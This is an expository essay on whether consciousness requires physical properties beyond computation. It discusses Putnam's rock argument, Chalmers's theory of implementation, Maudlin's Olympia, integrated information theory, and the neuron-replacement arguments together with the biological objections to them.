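# Can we know what physical properties consciousness requires? Human brains, alien minds and the limits of a single example

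## What a physical constraint on conscious computation is

Consciousness, in the sense that concerns philosophers of mind, is having experiences. There is something it is like to taste chocolate or scrape a knee, and presumably nothing it is like to be a bandage. Philosophers call this phenomenal consciousness, to distinguish it from being awake, being clever, or being able to talk about one's own states. Brains somehow give rise to it, and one popular account since the 1960s is that they do so by carrying out the right computation. A physical constraint on conscious computation is a physical or causal condition that a system must meet, beyond being describable as running a certain computation, for that computation to be conscious.

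The only systems anyone is sure are conscious are human brains and brains much like them. A human brain runs computations. It also works at a certain speed, feeds its signals back into itself, bathes its cells in hormones and neurotransmitters, generates electric fields, burns glucose, rebuilds its own membranes, and consists mostly of water and carbon compounds. Theorists have taken every candidate condition for consciousness from this one kind of system. Because every clear case has all of these properties, we can't tell from those cases which ones matter for consciousness.

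### Roles, realizers and substrates

Causing sleep is a role that a drug can fill. A barbiturate fills it by acting on the nervous system in a particular way, so the barbiturate is a realizer of that role. Another drug might fill the same role by a different mechanism. In a system with many connected roles, inputs cause internal states, which cause one another and eventually outputs. This pattern of causes and effects is the system's functional organisation, and it can be the same in very different materials. The substrate is the material together with its physical structure, such as vinyl for one copy of a song and magnetic tape for another. Implementation is the relation between a physical system and a computation it really carries out. A pocket calculator implements addition, but a stone with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it does not, and it is surprisingly hard to say exactly why.

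Computational functionalism is the view that carrying out the right computation is sufficient for consciousness, whatever physical mechanism does it. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, the philosopher David Chalmers calls the core of this view the thesis of computational sufficiency, which is that the right kind of computational structure is enough for having a mind. If this is true, the only physical conditions on consciousness are those a system must meet to compute at all.

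The physical requirements for computation are not demanding. Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, points out that most functional roles bring physical requirements with them. A weak photon cannot be a mousetrap, for example, because it cannot hold a mouse. A computation doesn't have to act on any particular kind of object. To run a given program, a machine needs only enough distinguishable physical states, some way of reading and changing its memory, and enough structure to make true all the "if this, then that" statements in the program, all of which clockwork could provide.

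"It runs the right computation" is also incomplete. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) separates two versions of the view using bubble sort and merge sort, which both put a list in order but by different steps. On one version, getting from the right inputs to the right outputs is enough for a mind, while on the other, the steps in between count too. A bigger gap is that "runs" doesn't specify what makes a physical system perform one computation rather than another. The paper describes a small device with two input wires and an output wire that carries 5 volts only when both inputs do. The device computes AND if we read 5 volts as 1 and 0 volts as 0, but OR if we swap the reading, even though its physical behavior is the same. If a choice of reading is all that decides what a system computes, and what it computes decides whether it is conscious,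 then whether it is conscious depends on how someone chooses to read it, a conclusion hardly anyone wants.

### Putnam's rock

As *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) recounts, Hilary Putnam did more than any other philosopher to establish computational functionalism. He publicly gave it up in 1988. In the appendix to his book *Representation and Reality*, he claims to prove that every ordinary open physical system, including a rock, implements every finite-state automaton.

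A finite-state automaton, about the simplest machine in the theory of computation, consists of a list of states and a rule for which state follows which. Putnam starts with automata that take no input, and his example alternates between two states, A and B. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, spells out what Putnam seems to require of a rock that implements it. There must be a mapping from the rock's physical states to A and B such that being in a state that maps to A causes the rock to enter a state that maps to B, and vice versa.

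Over the four minutes from noon, radiation and gravity from outside act on the rock all the time, so its exact microscopic condition never repeats. (Putnam calls this the Principle of Noncyclical Behavior, and Chalmers grants it.) Let s1 stand for all the microscopic conditions the rock passes through in the first minute, s2 for those of the second, and so on. Because nothing repeats, no condition belongs to more than one of these groups. We can then define a physical state a, which the rock is in whenever it is in s1 or s3, and a state b, which it is in whenever it is in s2 or s4.

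| Time | Rock's condition | Defined state | Automaton state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00–12:01 | s1 | a (s1 or s3) | A |
| 12:01–12:02 | s2 | b (s2 or s4) | B |
| 12:02–12:03 | s3 | a (s1 or s3) | A |
| 12:03–12:04 | s4 | b (s2 or s4) | B |

The rock goes through states a, b, a, b, which correspond under the mapping to A, B, A, B, the sequence the automaton was supposed to follow. Putnam's own example lasts seven minutes, but the argument works for any length of time and any inputless automaton. For an automaton with a million states, we can divide the afternoon into shorter intervals. If some inputless automaton were sufficient for a mind, this rock and every other rock would have that mind.

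Chalmers does not object that state a is not a real physical state, although this is the natural reply, since grouping s1 with s3 looks like cheating. Whether something has a mind is supposed to be an objective matter, so ruling out unnatural states would require an objective distinction between natural and unnatural ones, and he doubts that one exists.

Putnam concedes that a rock cannot implement an automaton with inputs and outputs, since it has the wrong inputs and outputs. But he claims that anything with the right outward behaviour implements every automaton with that behaviour. For example, one machine might output zero whatever number it receives, while another works out whether the number is prime and then outputs zero either way. By Putnam's construction, the first machine implements the second. Functionalists had always distinguished themselves from behaviourists by insisting that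 inner workings matter, but on Putnam's account this distinction disappears.

The argument is still in use. *From Maps to Metabolism* restates it as a reduction to absurdity, in which clouds, rivers and the economy would be conscious as well as rocks. The conclusion follows only if arbitrary systems implement arbitrary computations, and Chalmers attacks that premise.

### What Chalmers adds

A rock that happens to pass through a, b, a, b has matched the automaton's sequence of states, but on Chalmers's account it implements the automaton only if it would go to b whenever it was in a, however it got there. If someone picked the rock up halfway through a minute and warmed it in her hand, it would enter a microscopic state that appears nowhere in the table, and the supposed transition would fail. Putnam tried to prove that a determines b, but his proof relies on information about what acts on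 the rock during the following minute, which comes close to assuming what he set out to prove.

Automata also have states that a particular run never visits. If the rules include "from C go to D" but the run visits only A and B, Putnam's mapping assigns nothing in the rock to C or D. His mapping matches only one trace, the sequence of states on one occasion, and a videotape of someone's life can do that too.

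Chalmers shows that requiring a system to satisfy counterfactuals rules out much less than it first seems to. Suppose the rock contains a clock, a part that goes reliably through a sequence of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, a part that stays wherever someone sets it, such as scratches on the surface. We label each combined state by its clock reading and dial setting. With the dial at 1, we map the successive clock readings onto the automaton's actual run. With the dial at 2, we map them onto a run from a state that has not come up yet, and we continue with new settings until every state has been covered. Every conditional of the form "if it were in this state, it would go to that one" is then true, so any system with a clock and a dial implements every inputless automaton.

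He reasonably concludes that inputless automata are too simple to describe a mind, since nothing in them branches. Adding inputs gives branching, but a version of the trick still works. A system with a dial and a record of all its inputs implements every automaton with the same outward behaviour. If having a mind depended only on implementing the right automaton, two people who behave alike would be mentally alike provided that each carried a dial and a video camera to record their inputs.

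Chalmers's preferred repair is to give the states parts. In what he calls a combinatorial-state automaton, a state is a list of values, one for each of many components, and the rule for each component's next value can depend on all the others. To implement it, a physical system must have a separate region for each component, and every combination of values, including those that never occur, would have to lead to the right next combination. For example, three lamps might each turn on or off depending on what the other two are doing. A rock implements the lamps only if it has three separate parts that someone could set in any of the eight combinations, with the right next combination following each time. Dividing the afternoon into intervals does not provide such parts. The requirement is enormously stronger for a brain, which has billions of interacting neurons.

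Even this can be faked in principle, because a contrived mapping exists if every part of a system stores the complete history of every other part. But a fake with three components triples in size at each step, reaching about 5 × 10^47 times its original size after 100 steps. Chalmers thinks such systems should not count as implementations and suggests that requiring uniform causal mechanisms might exclude them, but he leaves the details open. He also worries that requiring "a separate region for each component" is too strict, since an ordinary computer with virtual memory moves its components around.

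This account already imposes a mild physical constraint, that a system must have independently variable parts whose causal links would hold even for inputs that never arrive. Any sturdy material could meet it. Chalmers calls an account of implementation the easy half of the story, and the hard half is showing that minds arise in virtue of such organisation. Not everyone grants the easy half. In *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, Shagrir considers one physical system that implements two automata at once, each sufficient for a mind. He takes this to undermine the claim that implementing the right computation is enough for a mind, while Chalmers accepts that such a system would have two minds. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) replaces Putnam's theorem with a weaker claim, that over a finite stretch of time every open system implements the trace of a program's run. This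 claim is harmless if a trace is never enough for experience, but why it should not be enough is less obvious than it sounds.

### Maudlin's Olympia

Tim Maudlin published the reason for doubt seven years before Chalmers's paper. He asks how little a machine could physically do while running a program for, say, a toothache, and his answer puts three claims in conflict. The first, held by computational functionalists, is that anything that runs the right program on the right data has the toothache. The second is that nothing has the toothache unless it is performing some nontrivial computation. The third, which he calls the supervenience thesis, is that two systems going through exactly the same physical activity during a period have the same experiences during that period, and that an inert object placed nearby, touching nothing, makes no difference.

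Maudlin begins with Klara, a machine of any design that runs the toothache program. Her memory is a row of water troughs, full for 1 and empty for 0. Because he knows the program and the starting data, he can work out in advance which trough she will visit at each step and whether she will fill it, drain it or leave it alone. He rearranges the troughs in the order of her visits, using pipes to join the copies of any trough she visits more than once. A simple arm can then sweep from left to right, filling and draining the troughs just as Klara would have. The arm alone computes nothing of interest, since it would do the same whatever the troughs contained, and the functionalist will agree that it has no toothache.

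He then puts a float beside each trough and chains it to a complete copy of Klara. A block of wood in the gears holds each copy at the corresponding stage of the program. If a trough held something unexpected, its float would move, the chain would pull out the block, and that copy would take over and continue correctly. The whole assembly, called Olympia, would respond properly to any data, so by the functionalist's definition it is running the program and should have the toothache.

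On the actual run, though, no float moves and no chain tightens. The arm only sweeps across the troughs, as it did before anyone attached the Klaras. The activity is the same, but the verdict on the toothache has changed, which contradicts the supervenience thesis.

Two variations make this harder to dismiss. In the first, someone slips a thin piece of metal between the gears of each frozen Klara, touching nothing. The copies would now jam if released, so Olympia no longer runs the program and the toothache should vanish. In the second, the chains rust over many runs until they would snap if pulled. On some run the toothache must stop, though nothing that happens on that run differs from the run before. Maudlin also applies the point to people. Suppose two recordings of every neuron in a brain match exactly, but between the recordings someone cut a synapse that played no part in either. The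 functionalist has to allow that the person might have been conscious the first time and not the second.

Colin Klein's chapter *Computation, consciousness, and "computation and consciousness"* connects the argument with anaesthesia, and with the puzzle that even a chemically inert gas such as xenon can abolish consciousness. Campero and colleagues report his observation that anaesthetics presumably work on neurons that would otherwise have fired, not on neurons that would have stayed silent anyway. This gives Maudlin's side some plausible support, though it depends partly on an assumption about how anaesthetics work.

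Maudlin argues only that running a program is not sufficient for consciousness. He says that a silicon or hydraulic brain might be conscious, and that for all he knows water pipes might have toothaches. A program might still be necessary, provided that the system's own physical activity, and not idle machinery beside it, directly supports the "what if" facts that make up the program.

Together, the two papers create a problem for functionalists. To exclude the rock, they must require a system to be disposed to respond to inputs that never come. But Olympia shows that the machinery behind such dispositions can be inactive while the experience is supposed to happen. Chalmers says in a note that Maudlin's argument needs a full treatment of its own, which the 1996 paper does not attempt.

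According to *Conscious Computations*, Maudlin confuses an algorithm for computing a function with the actual computations a machine performs. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) gives a more developed reply: if removing a part wouldn't change what a system is now doing, that part doesn't belong to the system's present causal structure, so the frozen Klaras were never part of Olympia's. This reply denies that Olympia is conscious but keeps the rest of the theory. However, many of a brain's neurons are silent at any given moment, and removing one that would have stayed silent anyway doesn't change the firing pattern. A defender of the reply needs to explain why the silent neuron belongs to the brain's present organisation when the frozen Klara doesn't belong to Olympia's. Otherwise, the brain's organisation is reduced to its trace, the sequence of states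 it actually goes through, which a rock can match.

### Candidate constraints

Counterfactual causal organisation is the constraint that comes out of the argument over the rock. The others start from some further feature of brains.

Timing is one example of a physical constraint. An abstract computation specifies the order of its steps but not their duration, so a step may take a nanosecond or a century. Campero and colleagues repeat Derek Shiller's question of whether an experience would stretch over the gap or skip it if someone paused the computation halfway through and left it for 1,000 years. Maudlin imagines a machine that performs one step every thousand years and lies disassembled for the other 999. He finds the idea that it is conscious exceedingly odd but admits that he cannot turn the oddness into an objection. Anyone who thinks consciousness requires a brain-like pace needs an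 argument that goes beyond this oddness.

Integrated information theory (IIT) is the best-known attempt to put the constraint in the hardware. Its proponents begin with axioms about what any experience is like and derive a measure, Φ (phi), of how far a system's parts form a single interlocking structure of causes and effects. Their core claim is that consciousness is this physical structure, and that what a system computes does not determine whether it has the structure. Campero and colleagues reproduce one of the proponents' demonstrations, in which three circuits, each with three on-off units, count eight input pulses and then produce an output, going through the same sequence of overall states. Because their units are connected differently, one circuit has a high Φ, another has a lower Φ, and the third splits into two smaller systems and has a Φ of zero as a whole. A feedforward circuit,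 in which signals never loop back, always has a Φ of zero. Since any input-output behaviour can be reproduced by some feedforward circuit, the theory implies that any behaviour could come from an unconscious system. A conventional computer has a low Φ even while it simulates a richly connected brain, because the simulated connections all pass through the same few physical components. IIT's proponents also flatly disagree with Maudlin about inactive elements, which they say contribute to consciousness.

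Neurons also affect one another outside their fixed connections. Transmitters diffuse, and the brain's electric fields slightly alter the firing of nearby cells. Earl Miller's laboratory has shown that the neurons holding a memory change from trial to trial, and he argues that the pattern in the field stays stable. In another experiment, visual neurons fired in synchrony when an animal attended to a stimulus and out of synchrony when it did not. Johnjoe McFadden concludes from such findings that the field binds colour, shape and place into one experience, and that conventional computers will never be conscious. The findings suggest only that fields accompany attention and may help memory, which is much weaker than his conclusion. As Campero and colleagues note, a computational theory can easily include oscillations too.

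Another proposed constraint is life. Organisms make and maintain their own parts, and the philosopher Evan Thompson holds that this self-production brings consciousness with it. Anil Seth and Ned Block propose other biological constraints. Requiring a specific chemistry goes further. Carbon compounds might be required because they have some inner nature that experience needs, or because they are the materials that can perform the functions it depends on. Rosa Cao's argument supports the second reason. She argues that anything that replaced a neuron would have to respond to a shifting variety of biochemical influences and keep rebuilding itself, which few materials can do.

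| Candidate constraint | Human brain | Digital computer running a brain simulation | Living alien with other biochemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual causal organisation | Yes | Probably; uncertain where simulated parts have no fixed place in the hardware | Probably, if it perceives and acts; uncertain how far the pattern resembles ours |
| Speed and timing | Yes | Depends on the machine: yes in real time, no if it runs far slower or pauses | Uncertain |
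| Causal integration in the hardware (IIT) | Yes, according to IIT | No on conventional chips, according to IIT | Uncertain; depends on feedback in whatever serves as its brain |
| Chemical or field signalling | Yes | No; it calculates numbers that stand for transmitters and fields | Uncertain; chemical signals seem likely, brain-like fields less so |
| Metabolism and self-maintenance | Yes | No | Yes, if that is what "living" means |
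| Specific chemistry | Yes | No | No, by description |

Nobody has examined an alien, so the last column is based on what the words "living" and "other biochemistry" imply, and is uncertain where they imply nothing. In the bottom two rows, a theorist who thinks consciousness needs life and one who thinks it needs our chemistry agree about every human and every present-day computer, and disagree only about the alien.

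A "no" in the computer column also means different things in different rows. Campero and colleagues classify fourteen objections, including some from quantum physics and analog processing, and grade each by its force. If an objection of the weakest grade is right, computation alone does not account for consciousness, but conscious digital machines remain possible. An objection of the middle grade would make them unlikely, and one of the strongest grade would make them impossible. They give IIT and the field theories the strongest grade, biological complexity the middle one, and self-production the weakest. Ordinary computers do not maintain themselves, but this does not show that no digital system could.

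### Where the implementation debate stands

Recent defenders of computation have mostly stopped arguing that any mapping from physical states to computational states is enough. In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, Ma and Kanai (2026) concede Putnam's point in full for what they call interpretation. The same voltage trace can stand for Beethoven's Fifth or for a list of share prices, and no fact about the voltage makes one reading better than the other. But they deny that the same holds for implementation, because whether a voltage opens the next gate in a circuit does not depend on what anyone calls it.

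Ma and Kanai turn this into two tests. First, a property that matters for consciousness must survive any renaming of the system's variables. Second, it must rest on parts that constrain one another, and it must show in how the system responds when someone changes one of those parts. A lookup table, which stores a ready-made answer for every input, fails because disturbing its internal parts produces no organised response. A thermostat's bimetallic strip passes the renaming test and bends reliably when warmed, but it fails the second test because it has only one variable, so nothing in it constrains anything else. A small network that settles into stored patterns, and returns to them when disturbed, passes both tests. Ma and Kanai do not think that such a network is conscious. A candidate must pass the tests to be more than an observer's label, but many unconscious things pass them too.

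Ma and Kanai accept that an observer still has to decide what counts as a part and what counts as an intervention, but they answer that these choices can be wrong in a way that labels cannot. If we divide a brain into the wrong parts, the effects we predict fail to appear, whereas renaming the parts changes none of our predictions. This seems right, and it makes universal implementation much harder to defend, but it does not establish how finely to divide the brain. A simulated chloroplast produces no glucose because making glucose requires real chemistry. If consciousness also depends on molecular processes, simulated brains will lack it for the same reason, but if it depends on a coarser causal pattern, they may have it. The two tests do not settle which it depends on, as their inventors say.

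*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) centres on the same open question. It arranges theories of consciousness by the level of description each takes to be critical: behaviour, computation, the system's intrinsic causal structure, the whole organism, or the organism together with its surroundings. It treats a requirement for a particular substrate as a limit on which materials can realise the organisation at a given level. In an illustrative exercise on current language models, the probability of consciousness ran from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on how much confidence was given to each level and how the evidence was read. The paper warns against treating this as a measured range, but the exercise does show how much the estimate depends on the choice of level, which no observation has yet settled.

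A physical constraint that requires, for example, the exact chemistry of human neurons is too narrow, because it would exclude an alien that feels pain in some other chemistry. A constraint that accepts any mapping from physical states to program states is too broad, because even rocks would satisfy it. Human brains satisfy both constraints, so checking a proposed constraint against human brains would not reveal either mistake.

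## The view that functional organisation is enough

Functionalists hold that anything with the right functional organisation is conscious, whatever it is made of. If consciousness required one particular material, a creature made of anything else would feel nothing, no matter how it behaved or how its insides worked, and functionalists find that hard to believe.

### Multiple realization

In the 1950s several philosophers proposed that pain is a type of brain state, as lightning is a type of electrical discharge. Putnam objected in 1967 that an octopus can presumably feel pain too, though its brain is very unlike ours. If pain were a single type of physical state, evolution would have had to produce that same type in mammals, reptiles and molluscs, and on any other planet with creatures that feel pain. In a passage that Cao (2022) quotes in *Multiple Realizability and the Spirit of Functionalism*,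 he called it "overwhelmingly probable" that some psychological properties are physically realized in different ways in different creatures. This thesis, known as multiple realization, was a premise in the most influential argument against identifying mental states with brain states, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*.

Jerry Fodor applied the idea to other sciences in *Special Sciences* (1974). Economists have laws about money, such as Gresham's law that bad money drives out good, and these hold whether people pay in coins, banknotes or shells. A physicist who listed everything that has ever served as money would find that the items had only their use in common. Fodor thought that psychological kinds are probably like this, so psychologists can state laws about memory or hunger without first learning what a creature is made of.

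The evidence for multiple realization is weaker than it looked in the 1970s. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale pointed out in 1999 that philosophers tend to describe pain loosely and brains in detail. Cao explains that human and octopus brains have about as much in common as human and octopus pain do when we describe the brains as loosely as the pain. The brains differ when described as an anatomist would describe them, but the octopus's pain probably also differs from ours at that level of detail.

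Putnam's example also has a problem specific to consciousness, because it depends on octopuses feeling pain. Someone who doubts that octopuses feel anything can agree that different physical systems can fill the roles of hunger and memory, and still deny that this is relevant to experience. To persuade that person, functionalists need an argument that starts only from a human being.

### Organisational invariance

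In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) tries to supply an argument that functional organisation is enough for consciousness. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red. He specifies a functional organisation much as he specified the many-part automata in his reply to Putnam's argument about a rock, and leaves open what the components are made of.

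A brain's organisation can be described at many levels. A very coarse description would have just two components, the left and right hemispheres. Chalmers picks a level fine enough to fix everything the system is disposed to do, and he thinks the level of individual neurons is probably sufficient. Two systems are functional isomorphs if they share this organisation and are in corresponding states. Without the condition about states, a sleeping person might count as an isomorph of their waking twin. The principle of organisational invariance is that any functional isomorph of a conscious system has experiences of exactly the same quality.

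He offers this as a law of nature. He grants that we can conceive of an isomorph that feels nothing, but we can also conceive of a world where relativity is false, and that is no evidence against relativity.

Opponents reply by describing strange systems with the same functional organisation as a brain. Ned Block imagined one made of the population of China, and John Searle imagined one made of water pipes. Both thought it bizarre to say that such a system had a mind. Chalmers answers that it is just as bizarre for a hundred billion neurons to have one, and yet they do. If intuition can't settle the matter, another argument is needed, and the neuron replacement thought experiment is meant to provide it.

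### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Zenon Pylyshyn described a replacement of this sort in 1980, and Tom Cuda described another in *Against Neural Chauvinism* (1985). Chalmers worked out the fullest version and repeated it in *The Conscious Mind* (1996). He imagines himself as the patient. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that the principle is false and that a silicon isomorph of him, called Robot, has no experience.

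The surgeons begin by replacing one neuron with a chip. Tiny transducers on the chip convert incoming electrical signals and ions into a digital signal, then convert the chip's result back into electrical and chemical outputs. The chip affects its neighbours exactly as the neuron would have. Next the surgeons replace the neuron beside it. The two chips can communicate digitally, so they no longer need transducers between them. As the silicon region grows, biochemistry remains only around its edge, until eventually none is left and the patient has become Robot.

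The man's behaviour never changes as chips replace his neurons, because each chip passes on whatever its neuron would have passed on. His mouth and tongue receive the same commands, so if a nurse asks whether he feels any different, he says no. He began with rich experience and, by hypothesis, has ended with none, so his experience either vanished all at once or faded.

If the experience vanished all at once, replacing a single neuron made the difference. The surgeons could then switch a whole field of experience on and off by swapping that neuron and its chip back and forth. They could even repeat the procedure inside the neuron, until replacing just a few molecules had the same effect. Chalmers thinks this very unlikely, because no known fundamental law contains such a jump. Small causes sometimes have large effects, as in the weather, but even there the effect varies continuously with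 the cause.

Suppose that experience fades. Halfway through, the patient (now called Joe) is at a basketball game. He sees tepid pink and murky brown where Chalmers would see bright red and yellow uniforms, and he feels a twinge where Chalmers would have a throbbing headache. Yet Joe exclaims about the vivid colours and complains about his head, because he is functionally just like Chalmers. He is conscious and reasons perfectly well, but he is wrong about everything he is experiencing.

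The argument's main premise is that a conscious and rational being whose thinking is unimpaired cannot be so badly mistaken about its own experience. Some blind patients deny that they are blind, but unlike Joe, they have damaged belief-forming mechanisms. Experience also fades in ordinary life, such as when we fall asleep, but our functioning fades with it.

Searle thought that Joe might realise he was going blind and want to cry out, but hear his own voice calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in Joe's head could constitute this horror. The remaining neurons are doing what they always did, and Searle is unlikely to say that the chips are having the new thoughts. This reply seems good, at least to anyone who holds that a change in belief requires some change in how the brain works.

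### Dancing qualia

The fading argument cannot show that Robot's experience is the same as ours. Perhaps Robot sees blue where we see red, and the patients in between see various purples. None of them has to be mistaken in the way Joe is, because each still has vivid colours and can tell them apart. Chalmers uses a switch to argue against this possibility.

Chalmers divides the series from himself to Robot into ten equal steps. Ten unnoticeable differences can't add up to the difference between red and blue, so two neighbours in the series must have noticeably different experiences even though at most a tenth of their brains differs. In his example, one is Chalmers, who sees red, and the other is Bill, who sees blue. The surgeons build a copy of Bill's silicon circuit, install it in Chalmers's head beside the neural circuit that does the same job, and add a switch between them. Switching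 to the silicon circuit makes him the same as Bill, except for the idle neurons, and switching back restores him. If someone flips the switch back and forth while he looks at an apple, his experience of it should alternate between red and blue. But his functional organisation stays the same throughout, so he notices nothing and carries on with what he was saying.

The premise this time is that we can notice large changes in our experience if we are rational and paying attention. It is harder to deny than the premise about Joe, because the change is sudden and happens while the subject is watching. Chalmers adds that the molecules in our neurons change all the time without affecting what the neurons do. If a change of material alone could alter experience, the colours we experience might be changing now without our noticing.

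He admits that the argument has gaps. A circuit that runs much faster or slower than the original can't just be switched in, so the argument doesn't quite rule out that speed matters (he suggests running the experiment on a slowed-down or speeded-up version of the original). It also doesn't rule out inversions too slight to notice, or changes at the unattended edge of vision. He finds all of these possibilities arbitrary, which is fair, but that doesn't refute them.

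### Whether to believe the patient

Chalmers remarks that surgeons might one day actually perform the switching experiment on him, and that everyone knows how it would go. He would report a constant red. He does not claim that this would be proof, but he thinks that it would be hard to dispute. It is actually very weak evidence. The set-up guarantees the report, since anyone with his organisation would give it, including someone whose colours really were dancing. (Susan Schneider's chip test, which also relies on what people say after part of their brain becomes silicon, faces a version of this problem.)

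Pober and Schwitzgebel believe that consciousness can exist in many materials, but in *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness* they think it reasonable to distrust reports that a patient makes midway through the procedure. The argument is meant for people who don't believe Robot when it claims to be conscious, and it isn't clear why they should believe a patient whose brain is half Robot's.

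Chalmers supports his premise by pointing out that, in every case we know of, conscious beings are generally right about their experience. But all of those beings have brains made entirely of neurons. Someone who thinks neurons matter to experience may also think they matter to the link between having an experience and judging it correctly. Godfrey-Smith (2023) reports in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds* that Block finds replacement arguments question-begging for a related reason: the dispute is about whether felt experience would stay the same even if behaviour stayed exactly the same.

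The thought experiments still have value. Chalmers presents them as showing a difficulty with the claim that the material matters, and the difficulty is real. Anyone who makes that claim must accept that experience and judgement could fail to match in a brain with nothing functionally wrong with it.

### What a neuron does besides fire

All this assumes that a chip could do everything done by the neuron it replaces. Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher of biology at the University of Sydney, denies this, as do Cao and Block. In the simplest picture, a neuron adds up its inputs and either fires or doesn't. Real neurons do much more, and a replacement would have to do it too.

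The membrane of a neuron contains tens of thousands of ion channels, which are pores that let charged atoms through and so control whether an electrical pulse travels onward. Different channels respond to different chemicals. Some signals do not use the brain's wiring. Nitric oxide passes through cell membranes and acts on structures inside. Other transmitters seep slowly into the fluid between cells, and some neurons exchange many kinds of molecule directly through openings called gap junctions. A chip that replaced a neuron but had only the right synapses could not receive these signals or send them to neighbouring cells.

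Neurons also depend on glial cells, which support them and influence their activity. Cao cites work on fruit flies in which astrocytes, a type of glial cell, directly controlled startle responses. Blood flow also affects neurons, through both the amount of blood that arrives and the chemicals it carries.

A chip that produces the right output late has not performed a neuron's function, because a small difference in when a signal arrives can have large effects further on. The time a signal takes depends on the lengths of the fibres that carry it. Many changes also build up slowly inside a cell without making it fire. A neuron that receives the same stimulus repeatedly responds differently each time, and Godfrey-Smith (2016), in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, regards this sensitivity to history as raw material for learning. Cao suggests counting a neuron's internal changes among its outputs,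 because they alter what it will do next.

In theory, a fast enough chip could calculate all of this, since computers can simulate chemistry, but Cao points out that simulating a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes massive computing resources. The chip would have to keep up with a whole cell in real time, in roughly the space of a cell. *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism* adds that it would also need energy, which most writers on minds and computers ignore. Pober and Schwitzgebel conclude that probably only another biological neuron could match a neuron's full profile. This concession carries some weight because a working chip would have immediately established the conclusion they were arguing for.

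Godfrey-Smith goes further and doubts that "perfect functional duplicate" means anything. Suppose the chip takes a millisecond longer than the neuron, or two processes that used to coincide are now slightly out of step. He thinks it is an ill-posed question how large these differences can be in a perfect duplicate, because functional similarity comes in degrees.

If he is right, Joe's brain works more and more differently as the chips go in, and his behaviour changes in small ways too. If his experience fades, it fades along with his functioning, as it does when someone falls asleep, and Chalmers himself does not find that strange. In the dancing case, flipping the switch would also cause some sudden change in how the patient thinks and acts.

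Godfrey-Smith's objection is about function. He is not claiming that a silicon brain might do everything ours does and feel nothing because it is silicon. Schwitzgebel, in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, similarly distinguishes the claim that computers can't match what conscious animals do from the claim that they might match it in broad outline but still lack some low-level process that experience requires. He suggests reading Godfrey-Smith as making the first claim, Searle as making the second, and Block as exploring both. Godfrey-Smith concedes that his objection does not show that biological details matter, since a very different machine might still reproduce everything important.

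### Whether the duplicates must be buildable

Chalmers anticipated part of this objection. Surgeons already fit artificial arms and legs, and he sees no reason in principle why they could not fit artificial neurons. If the only obstacle were technical, such as a lack of room in the skull, he doesn't see how that could affect what experience depends on. If silicon can't do what neurons do, then no silicon system can have the same functional organisation as a brain. That would not refute his principle, which applies only to systems that share the same functional organisation.

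His critics can agree with that last point, and Cao explicitly does. She doubts whether anything else could have the brain's organisation, which is compatible with the claim that whatever had it would have the same experience. Mogensen notes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle could be true even if the actual laws of nature allowed no conscious system without neurons and glia.

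The principle that every isomorph of a conscious brain is conscious can therefore be true whether or not anyone could build an isomorph. But it applies to other materials only if the laws of nature allow isomorphs made from them. If the only possible isomorph of a brain is another brain, the principle covers only brains. In Cao's example, a functionalist has no objection to a green brain as such, because the brain's greyish pink colour is not one of its functional properties. But probably no collection of materials that looks green could do everything the brain's own materials do, and if so, a requirement about function alone already excludes green brains.

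Chalmers has another reply that is harder to dismiss. He argues that some replacements are surely possible, perhaps swapping one protein for a slightly different one. If experience survives those because the organisation survives, it would be arbitrary to deny that it would survive a larger replacement that preserved the organisation equally well. This supports the principle, but it doesn't show how far from our own chemistry such replacements could go.

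Chalmers has also tried to lower the standard that a duplicate must meet. Brains are noisy, so a neuron's response to a given input falls somewhere within a range. At Godfrey-Smith's talk, Chalmers cited his argument in *The Conscious Mind* that an artificial part need only respond within that range, since the brain itself can't reliably do better. Godfrey-Smith answers that neurons' activity keeps changing them, so differences accumulate that a comparison of single responses would miss.

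These differences do accumulate, but differences also accumulate without any surgery. If random noise in someone's brain had gone differently on Monday, her brain would be in a somewhat different state by Friday, and nobody would suppose that she had lost consciousness. Godfrey-Smith needs the artificial brain to change in a different way from a living one, not just to reach a different state. He thinks it would, and computers are indeed built to change as little as possible through use, but we can't learn from the replacement thought experiment how much this matters to experience.

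### The grain problem

Chalmers says that if glia play a real part, they are components too, and the surgeons must also replace them. He could say the same of blood flow and nitric oxide. Each addition makes it more credible that a duplicate would share our experience, but less likely that anything other than a brain could be a duplicate.

The finer the organisation we require, the fewer systems share it. This grain problem isn't limited to minds. Pober and Schwitzgebel observe that a corkscrew can be made of many materials, but a corkscrew of moulded plastic in one exact shape can't. Chalmers says the grain must be fine enough to fix behavioural dispositions, but this doesn't solve the problem, because dispositions can also be specified more or less finely. Two systems may both be disposed to catch a ball, while one reaches for it slightly sooner and varies more from catch to catch.

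| What has to match | What could share it with a human brain | What the replacement argument would show, if sound |
|---|---|---|
| Broad connections among sensing, memory and action | Perhaps an octopus, an alien or a robot | Little, because their inner workings differ and experience might differ with them |
| How each neuron responds and which others it affects | A silicon copy, if chips could match neurons | That the copy has the same experience |
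| Ion channels, diffusing chemicals and slow changes within cells | Probably only living brains, and no two of them exactly | The same, but for almost nothing except brains |

Critics of functionalism have long accused its rivals of the opposite fault, chauvinism, which is denying minds to creatures because they are built differently from us. Cao accepts that a very fine-grained functionalism leads back to chauvinism, because only our sort of biology can perform the functions it requires. *Minds, machines, and molecules* describes Godfrey-Smith's position as a functionalism of this kind, in which sentience depends on the scale, context and randomness of activities within living things. Cao is more hopeful about copying narrow abilities under restricted conditions, where far fewer of the brain's properties matter.

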